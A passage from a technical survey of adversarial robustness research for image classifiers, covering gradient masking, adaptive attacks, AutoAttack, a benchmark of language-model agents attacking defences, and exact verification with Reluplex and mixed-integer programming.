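The designers of local intrinsic dimensionality presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. Cascade adversarial training held up partly because its designers had claimed little for it. They tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, a perturbation budget at which ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

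One of the breaks was faulty. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) describes a method that randomly switches off units in an already trained network and scales up the rest. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), Carlini reported that he had implemented this defence incorrectly for the 2018 study. Once he corrected the implementation, the published attack no longer worked. A slightly changed attack that used BPDA cut accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031, so the defence was still broken, but for more than two years the evidence for this had come from an attack on an incorrect implementation.

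### Thermometer encoding, from 80% to 30%

Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding in response to the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly. The encoding replaces each colour value with a row of digits, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, the k-th digit is 1 if the value is above k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves every digit the same and occasionally flips one.

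Gradient descent cannot work directly on the discrete digits that thermometer encoding produces, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack that could, called LS-PGA. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy against this attack. When they also trained the network on adversarial examples from LS-PGA, it kept 80%.

In their own results, adversarial examples made on a different network with ordinary adversarial training cut the network's accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under white-box attack. An attacker who knows the network can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse than transferred examples is missing some adversarial examples.

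Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA. For the k-th digit they used the smooth function

min( max( x − k/10, 0 ), 1 )

which rises steadily from zero once x passes k/10. Rounding it up gives back the original digit. (Their paper has it rounded down, which looks like a slip, since that would give zero for almost every value.) The attack used the real digits on the forward pass and the slopes of this function on the backward pass.

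Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, no better than an ordinary network's. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy against LS-PGA and then reduced it to 30% with the new attack. Adversarial training without any encoding keeps 47% accuracy at this budget, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The training examples came from a weak attack, and the network had learned to resist only that attack.

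### The one-input network under attack

Gradient masking can occur without a mechanism designed to cause it, as it does in the one-input network at ε = 1. FGSM and PGD never move when started from the clean input, and ten random restarts of PGD all miss the failure about 5.6% of the time.

Two other experiments would expose the problem. The first is to raise the budget. PGD from the clean input still finds nothing at ε = 100, and since no classifier can withstand unlimited changes, the attack must be at fault. The second is to try random inputs within the allowed range. The network is wrong from 11/12 to 1, which is 1/24 of that range, so 100 random guesses have about a 98.6% chance of finding an error. Random search should not beat a search that follows the gradient. In an image with thousands of pixels, though, the misclassified region may be far too small to hit by guessing.

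Averaging the gradient also helps here, even though the network makes no random choices. Suppose the attacker adds noise drawn evenly from [−1, 1] to the clean input and averages the slope of the margin. One eighth of the draws land where the slope is +1, one quarter land where it is −3, and the rest land where it is zero. The average is

1/8 × 1 + 1/4 × (−3) = −0.625

so the margin falls, on average, as x increases. The attack moves right and keeps going until it reaches x = 1.

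With noise from [−0.5, 0.5], however, a quarter of the draws land where the slope is +1 and none land where it is −3. The average slope is +0.25, so the attack moves left, away from the failure. An evaluator who tried only the narrower noise would report 100% accuracy under an attack that looked well suited to this network.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

After these studies, designers began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them. According to their case studies, three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive analysis, so "nearly all" slightly overstates the share in this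 group. The designers of twelve defences checked and agreed with the results, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues picked each of the thirteen defences because it illustrated a different idea, so the study does not measure the failure rate of defences in general. But they decided on the list before they knew the results, and they reported every case.

Six of the CIFAR-10 results show how much the numbers changed. The L∞ budget was about 0.031, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

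| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Problem with the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, each too small |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | No averaging over randomness |
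| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged failed attacks, not gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% | Objective could rise without causing an error |

Breaking the ensemble diversity defence required no new ideas. Its designers had trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes and attacked the group with ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times larger, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Making three attempts per image then lowered it to 7%. They next added an attack that starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it lowered accuracy to 0%. Each stronger attack lowered the upper bound on the same networks' robust accuracy.

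The designers of the error-correcting codes reported that accuracy fell to nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. They took the fall as evidence that their gradients were sound, but accuracy that high was a sign of masking. At that ε, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, because every pixel value lies within 0.5 of the middle of the scale. No classifier can be right about that grey image for more than one of the ten classes, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on a balanced test set. The masking came from a chain of exponentials and logarithms that cancelled out mathematically but ruined the gradients numerically. Removing the chain and using a better loss brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated attempts at each wrong class lowered it further.

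k-winners-take-all masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the input can alter which values survive and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, the same method that works on the one-input network.

Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust, so rerunning the adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence is not enough to evaluate a new one. They conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence and that no automated tool can replace this.

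Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do the work. With the models of early 2025, their best agent on real research code broke 21% of the defences. Another agent broke 75% of a set rewritten for teaching but only 13% of the real ones. They also counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. (They credit the 2018 study with eight breaks, but the study itself reports seven.)

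Gradient masking still occurs, often by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks that are often so confident that rounding turns their gradients into zeros, much as in distilled networks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey, lists evaluations that used incorrect gradients for defences that clean images with a diffusion model. The same problem occurs in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) criticises defences against attacks that reconstruct training data, because the defences' designers altered the gradients and then kept testing with fixed attacks.

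### What a successful attack refutes

Designers of broken defences can reply that their idea may still have merit, even though the attack exposed a weak evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues largely agree. They write that some versions of these techniques may well improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this must support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

The reply is strongest for defences that kept some robustness under the stronger attack. ME-Net deletes random pixels, fills in the gaps and classifies the result. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and filling and attacked the classifier directly, they could not push its accuracy below 10% at ε = 8/255, where an ordinary network drops to 0%. The classifier had received no adversarial training, so learning from images with missing pixels had apparently made it somewhat more robust. The dropout detector is a similar case,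 since evading it on CIFAR-10 required perturbations several times larger.

It is much weaker for k-winners-take-all, whose only purpose was to spoil the gradient. It also fails when a simpler network does as well or better. Mixup inference mixes each image with others before classifying it, and the new attack reduced its accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as the 42.5% of its base network alone. Adversarial training worked better alone than when combined with either thermometer encoding or k-winners-take-all.

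*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one, and found that combinations of detectors were not much harder to beat than their individual parts.

Another version of the reply is that real attackers know less than white-box attacks assume. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines nine defences to see whether those that fail against a white-box attacker still help against a weaker one. They might, but that claim needs its own threat model and tests. Keeping a defence secret may also add little protection. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on different data, the examples they made against the copy fooled the original 98% of the time.

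Evaluators can sometimes tell real robustness from gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. For one compression model, the attack worked about as well with random noise as with the real gradient, so the gradient had given it almost no guidance and the apparent robustness came from masking. With other models that restored more realistic detail during decompression, accuracy under attack rose sharply. Their loss surfaces were no more jagged than those of the less realistic versions, which suggests that this gain was real, although the evidence still comes from failed attacks.

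## Better attack tests, and what they still leave open

Most of the broken defences had passed tests that were too weak or badly set up, and their designers had often missed signs of this in the results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists these signs and explains how to look for them. Carlini had helped break defensive distillation, and one of its inventors, Papernot, co-wrote the paper with him.

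### Checks on the attack

A working attack cannot produce certain results, so an evaluator who sees one of them knows that something is wrong with the attack.

The first check is to remove the limit on the perturbation budget, which exposes the failed PGD attack on the one-input network. The attack should then succeed on 100% of images. If it doesn't, the evaluator has applied it incorrectly, or the defence has made its gradients useless. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The curve should never rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Some robustness claims can be ruled out without running an attack. On MNIST, the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can have a median minimum adversarial distance above that.

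The second check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first run stopped too early. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence needed a million. The ensemble diversity defence would have failed this check, because its accuracy kept falling as the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 250. An attack can pass the check and still be weak. For example, PGD started from the clean input of the one-input network never moves, so doubling its steps changes nothing.

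The third check compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. Gradient-free attacks have less information, so they should almost never do better, either on average or on individual images. If they do, the likely cause is gradient masking. The same goes for transferred examples and random noise, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. But in 2019 gradient-free attacks did poorly against defences that make random choices, so an evaluator could learn little from their failure against such a defence.

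Other checks detect more specific errors:

| Check | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Compare a many-step attack with FGSM | If FGSM does better, the many-step attack has a bug or a poor step size |
| Fix the random choices of a randomised defence | If the attack still fails, it is faulty, because randomness is no longer stopping it |
| Remove the defence and attack the rest of the network | If the rest still looks robust, some other component is disrupting the attack |
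| Run a new attack on a network known to be weak | If it fails there, it may not work on any network |
| Use attacks that the network did not train on | If accuracy drops, the network had learned to resist one attack only |

Evaluators who run several attacks should combine the results image by image. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, one attack breaks 30 of them and another breaks a different 30. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 70%, but only 40 images survived both.

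The guidelines also correct Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, which tested detectors against an attacker unaware of them to show that some failed even then. Some later researchers took this as support for testing against such an attacker. In the guidelines, Carlini and Wagner regret not having ruled that out. The guidelines call this kind of test a bare minimum that does not show whether a defense withstands further attacks.

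Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some useless defences to pass every check, and noted that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, had not gone through all of them.

### AutoAttack

Some designers tried to follow the guidelines and still overestimated their defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network, dataset and norm. The user supplies only the network, images, norm and ε.

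Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the first check comes after step 22, the second after step 41, and later ones at shorter intervals. The attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size has not changed. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far, so the search covers a wide area first and a smaller one later. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness.

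The first version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy, which fails when the logits are very large, as in distilled networks. The second uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form this is

DLR(x) = −m(x) / (z₁ − z₃)

where m(x) is the margin and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is the same. (Dividing by z₁ − z₂ instead would give −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack would have nothing to follow.) The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the softmax but still grows with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt it too. AutoAttack uses a variant of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

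The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake instead of the highest loss within a budget. It also targets nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, not gradients, so AutoAttack includes the guidelines' third check. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For 48 of them, it found lower accuracy than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which the designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. In nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy was always below the reported figure, and for one defence it fell from 47.6%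 to 9.9%. For three of these tests, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs and left out FAB.

These CIFAR-10 results show why a single attack would not have been enough. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the perturbation budget is 8/255 or very close to it.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
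| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| A defence by Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| A defence by Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

FAB did not break a single image of the k-winners-take-all network, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did much better than the three attacks that do, which is the sign of gradient masking described in the guidelines. Even so, the robust accuracy estimate of 18.50% was far too high. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of this type of defence to 0.16%, though the two teams may have attacked different trained copies.

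Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that they and others started in 2020, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It generally admits only networks that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when they classify, because a standard attack is least reliable on networks that don't meet these conditions. It also invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers and lists the lower accuracy when one beats AutoAttack.

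### A defence that AutoAttack misjudges

A fixed test misses the same weaknesses every time. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence called DUCAT, which pairs each real class with a dummy class, so a ten-class network has twenty logits. DUCAT trains the network to assign clean images to their real class and adversarial examples to the matching dummy class. When the network outputs "dummy cat" for an adversarial image of a cat, the program converts the output to "cat", which is correct.

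Suppose there are two real classes and the logits for an image of a cat are 5 for cat, 3 for dummy cat, 1 for dog and 0 for dummy dog. An ordinary attack tries to push any other logit above the cat's, and dummy cat is the closest. If the attack lowers cat to 4 and raises dummy cat to 6, it has reached its goal, but the final answer is still "cat". A useful attack has to make this quantity negative:

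max(cat, dummy cat) − max(dog, dummy dog)

The difference rose from 5 − 1 = 4 before the attack to 6 − 1 = 5 afterwards, so the attack moved away from a real error.

DAWA attacks both logits of the pair. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms, one for the real class and one for the dummy, and the larger logit gets more weight. The weight shifts smoothly from one to the other, which worked better than switching abruptly. Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT in combination with three kinds of adversarial training, at ε = 8/255:

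| Data and training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under DAWA, 100 steps | Under DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
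| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

(For the first network, a chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA attack.)

An attack that outperformed AutoAttack within three steps halved the first network's apparent robustness. The network's gradients were usable, but they led AutoAttack to the wrong inputs. RobustBench's entry conditions would not exclude such a network, since it makes no random choices and has no optimisation loop. The 2019 checklist does cover the problem, because it includes changing the loss so that the attack causes a real misclassification, but evaluators have to understand the defence to know which loss to use.

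Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the first network's robustness at 58.61%, but no attack can certify robustness, as their own results illustrate. DAWA can't either. Its longer version, which also targets particular wrong classes, lowered accuracy by a further 0.8 to 6 points, so a better attack might lower it again.

### Can a language model design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen attacks by reading the defence's paper for weaknesses and then studying its code. If software could do this work, every new defence could get an adaptive test. AutoAdvExBench measures how close language models have come to doing it.

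Carlini and colleagues started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted on a preprint server over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, mainly because it relied on outdated software, which left them with 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which had been rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

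The agent may receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, a budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that stay within the budget. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. Their own agent first gets the classifier to run, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and finally extends this to a many-step attack. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on real code in the first version of the study, the agent completed these four stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively.

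Most of the failures therefore came before any attack had started. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version does not contain. The best agent never found a way around obfuscated gradients. Access to the defence's paper or to a published attack on the defence did not help.

In the final version of the study, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported higher scores:

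| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models broke almost the same number of simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones as the other model. Testing only on the simplified defences would not have shown that difference. The scores predate the 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

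A perfect score may be impossible for any agent, because some of the defences may be robust enough to stay above the threshold. Adversarial training comes close to that threshold. The CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's test had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and kept 44.04% under AutoAttack, just over half its clean accuracy. An agent may fail to break a defence because the agent is weak or because the defence is robust, and the score does not show which.

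### Is the test unfair to defences?

Some researchers object that the field asks too much of defences and too little of attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) points out that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up across models, datasets and adaptive attackers without making the system slow or inaccurate. Zhang argues that this asymmetry rewards attack research and leaves the field with too few usable protections.

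As evidence, Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In other surveys the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The first figure depends heavily on which reviews are included. If each paper is counted once for every review that cites it, the ratio is about 1.4. Removing one review of black-box attacks lowers that to 1.1, and removing one review of certified robustness raises it to 1.9. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews do not measure the field's whole output. The 2019 guidelines give a very different ratio, of ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-evaluates published defences. Both ratios can be right, because many attack papers introduce new attacks without re-testing published defences.

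Attacks and defences are held to different standards because they make different kinds of claims. Zhang notes that defence claims are implicitly universal, while attack claims "need only be existential". A single adversarial example refutes a universal claim, and no publishing reform can change that. Carlini and colleagues make the same point in the guidelines when they call robustness a negative goal, because the designer has to show that no attack works.

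Designers can, however, choose how much to claim, and a modest claim with a clear threat model is easier to defend than a general one. Under the guidelines, designers should state a threat model and attackers should stay within it. If designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger L2 change does not refute the claim, even if the change is small in another norm.

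Part of Zhang's complaint still holds despite this answer. Some privacy attacks work best in conditions that rarely occur in practice, such as training on one example at a time. They show that a weakness exists but may exaggerate how serious it is. Reviewers could demand more realistic tests, which would make attack papers more informative but would not make it easier to establish that a defence is robust.

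### How far above the truth

For the first DUCAT network, the upper bound on robust accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. Neither bound shows how much lower the true robust accuracy might be.

One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's test also had a formal guarantee. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The designers had also trained the network so that a verifier could analyse it, and the verifier had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. If the proof is correct, the true robust accuracy is between 93.32% and 93.96%, and no future attack can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. The 44.04% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from attacks alone, so that network's robust accuracy could be close to 44.04% or far lower.

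## Exact verification, and grading attacks against the true minimum

An exact verifier can close the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because for each input it finds either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. It can also find the minimum adversarial distance. Since 2017 researchers have graded attacks by how far their best results are from this minimum, though mostly on very small networks.

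### Checking cases instead of inputs

A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). If we fix which units are on, the network becomes linear. Finding an input with a negative margin is then a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly, even with thousands of variables.

The one-input network has two units, so there are four cases to check. Three correspond to the pieces of its margin, and the fourth is impossible because no x is both below 0.25 and above 0.5. At ε = 1, checking the cases finds the failure that begins at x = 11/12, which PGD never reaches from the clean input. At ε = 0.9, the smallest margin in any case is 2.75 − 2.7 = 0.05, so the network is robust at that ε. The earlier argument from the steepest slope could only certify it up to ε = 1/3.

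A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An exact verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### How Reluplex searches

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. Simplex starts with values that satisfy every equation, though some variables may lie outside their limits. It then brings one variable at a time back within its limits, rearranging the equations where necessary so that this variable can change. This can push another variable out of range, which a later step corrects. If a variable is out of range and no allowed change to another variable would bring it closer, the problem has no solution.

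Reluplex gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree temporarily. Suppose it searches the one-input network at ε = 1 for a margin of zero or less, starting from x = 0, where the margin is 1:

1. It raises the second unit's output from 0 to 0.25, which brings the margin down to 0. The unit's input is still −0.5, so its input and output disagree.
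2. It sets that input to 0.25, which moves x to 0.75. The first unit's input is now 0.5, but its output is still 0.
3. It sets the first unit's output to 0.5. Keeping the margin at 0 then requires an output of 0.375 from the second unit, which disagrees with its input again.
4. Further repairs move x to 0.875, then to 0.906, and on towards 11/12 without ever reaching it.

To avoid such endless repairs, Reluplex treats a unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases after repairing it five times. If the second unit is off, the margin is at least 1, so that case contains no failure. If it is on, x is at least 0.5, so the first unit must be on too. The remaining linear program has the solution x = 11/12.

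Working out one unit's state from the limits on others avoids much of the splitting. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest. They proved that the method is sound and complete, but their program used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle lead to a false proof. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, still builds on the method.

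### Collision avoidance for drones

The first practical case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Engineers had trained a prototype replacement made up of 45 networks that together took up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

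Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a fault in a situation that nobody simulated. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties over whole ranges of inputs. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved another property, concerning a distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks in a total of four and a half days, and ran out of time on the other four. For one network it found an input where the advice was inconsistent with the table, confirming a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations.

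They also tested the robustness of one network at five inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a budget of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1, because a larger region leaves more units undecided.

On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight. The best of five general-purpose solvers, Gurobi, solved three.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Their proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" is 1 − C, and a network can compute the clause "A or B or C" as

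1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C))

This is 1 if at least one letter is true and 0 otherwise, so all n clauses hold exactly when their values add up to n. A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

One step of the published proof contains a small error. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof adds a component that is meant to force each input x close to one end. For a small number s, this component computes ReLU(s − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + s), and the proof requires the output to lie between 0 and s, but every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement. Requiring the output to equal s repairs the step, since only x = 0 and x = 1 produce that value. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extended the proven result to the special case of finding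 an adversarial example within a norm budget.

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks, which may be very different from trained ones. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, or that a larger network always takes longer. An attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would face the same worst case, but in practice, attacks on undefended networks often succeed within a few steps.

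Successful attacks are easier to check than claims of robustness. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by measuring the change to the input and running the network once, but nobody knows an equally short check that works for every claim that no adversarial example exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether there is none is coNP-complete.

Marro and Lombardi also compared attacking a network with training a robust one. An attacker needs only one input that fools the network, while a trainer needs weights that give the right answer for every allowed input. Checking each candidate set of weights is therefore a verification problem, which makes robust training Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even with a single training image. Most researchers believe such problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

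Marro and Lombardi consider this a reasonable explanation for why attackers keep breaking published defences. It is suggestive at best, because attackers usually succeed even though their worst case is also hard. Some of the less formal advantages Marro and Lombardi list seem to fit what happened to the defences of 2017 to 2020 better. An attacker can study the finished defence and concentrate on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing accuracy.

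Their paper also describes a defence that reverses the asymmetry. It runs an exact attack on every incoming input and rejects the input if any point within ε of it is classified differently. If an attacker moves x to a misclassified x′ within ε, then x is also within ε of x′ and has a different class, so the defence rejects x′. The defence requires an exact search for every input, and it also rejects unmodified inputs that lie near a boundary between classes.

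### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the on/off choice into the constraints themselves. Take a unit with input z and output y, where z always lies between l and u. They add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, so the unit is off. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, so the unit is on. A mixed-integer solver solves such problems by branching on the values of a.

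A unit doesn't need the variable a if its input z cannot change sign. In the one-input network at ε = 0.2, both units have negative inputs throughout the allowed range, so the margin is always 1 and the proof requires no branching. Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick, rough limits on every unit's input, then spend more time only on units that could still be either on or off.

One of their MNIST networks, trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, had 4,804 units. At ε = 0.1, only 121 of these were undecided for an average image, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same layout but ordinary adversarial training had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds.

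How the limits enter the constraints matters just as much. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, the mean time on the first network rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour. With all their improvements, they found minimum adversarial distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did. They used Gurobi, which had done poorly in the Reluplex comparison, so much of the gain probably came from how they set up the problem. Later verifiers that rely on faster bounds handle larger networks.

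### How close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to measure how far the attack's results were from the true minimum.

Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights and 24 units in each hidden layer, and it classified 97% of digits correctly. They took ten test images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 runs per network and norm. Each run began with an adversarial example from the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose distance from the original image gave an upper bound on the minimum, and with a lower bound of zero. They then picked a distance between the two bounds and used Reluplex to check whether any input within it was classified as the target digit. The upper bound fell if there was one, and otherwise the lower bound rose. The search stopped when the bounds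 were less than 0.001 apart.

Each such check halves the interval, so a starting distance of 0.042 needs about six of them. The attack's result is a good starting point because a smaller interval needs fewer checks, and each check takes a lot of computation.

Carlini and colleagues used two norms, L∞ and L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Reluplex could express L1 because |t| = ReLU(2t) − t, but this adds a ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels. They also repeated the experiment on a network with adversarial training. These are the means for the runs that finished:

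| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack | True minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Plain, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(The last column averages the percentages from individual runs, so it differs from the gap between the two means.)

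Carlini and colleagues set aside the plain network's L1 result because so few runs had finished. The L∞ result also has a selection problem. The attack's mean distance was 0.063 over all 90 runs, which implies a mean of about 0.078 for the 52 that did not finish. The attack's accuracy is therefore known only for the closer adversarial examples.

Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many runs the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was between 21% and 47% below, depending on the target. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example and then settled on one farther away. Starting the search with a small step towards the closest example led gradient descent to find it, but random first steps did not help much.

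Carlini and colleagues read the results as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The average gap supports this, but the failure of random steps is a reason for caution. The conjecture rested partly on the similar results of searches from many random starting points, and such searches can all miss the best adversarial example even when their results are similar.

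### Adversarial training, measured by proof

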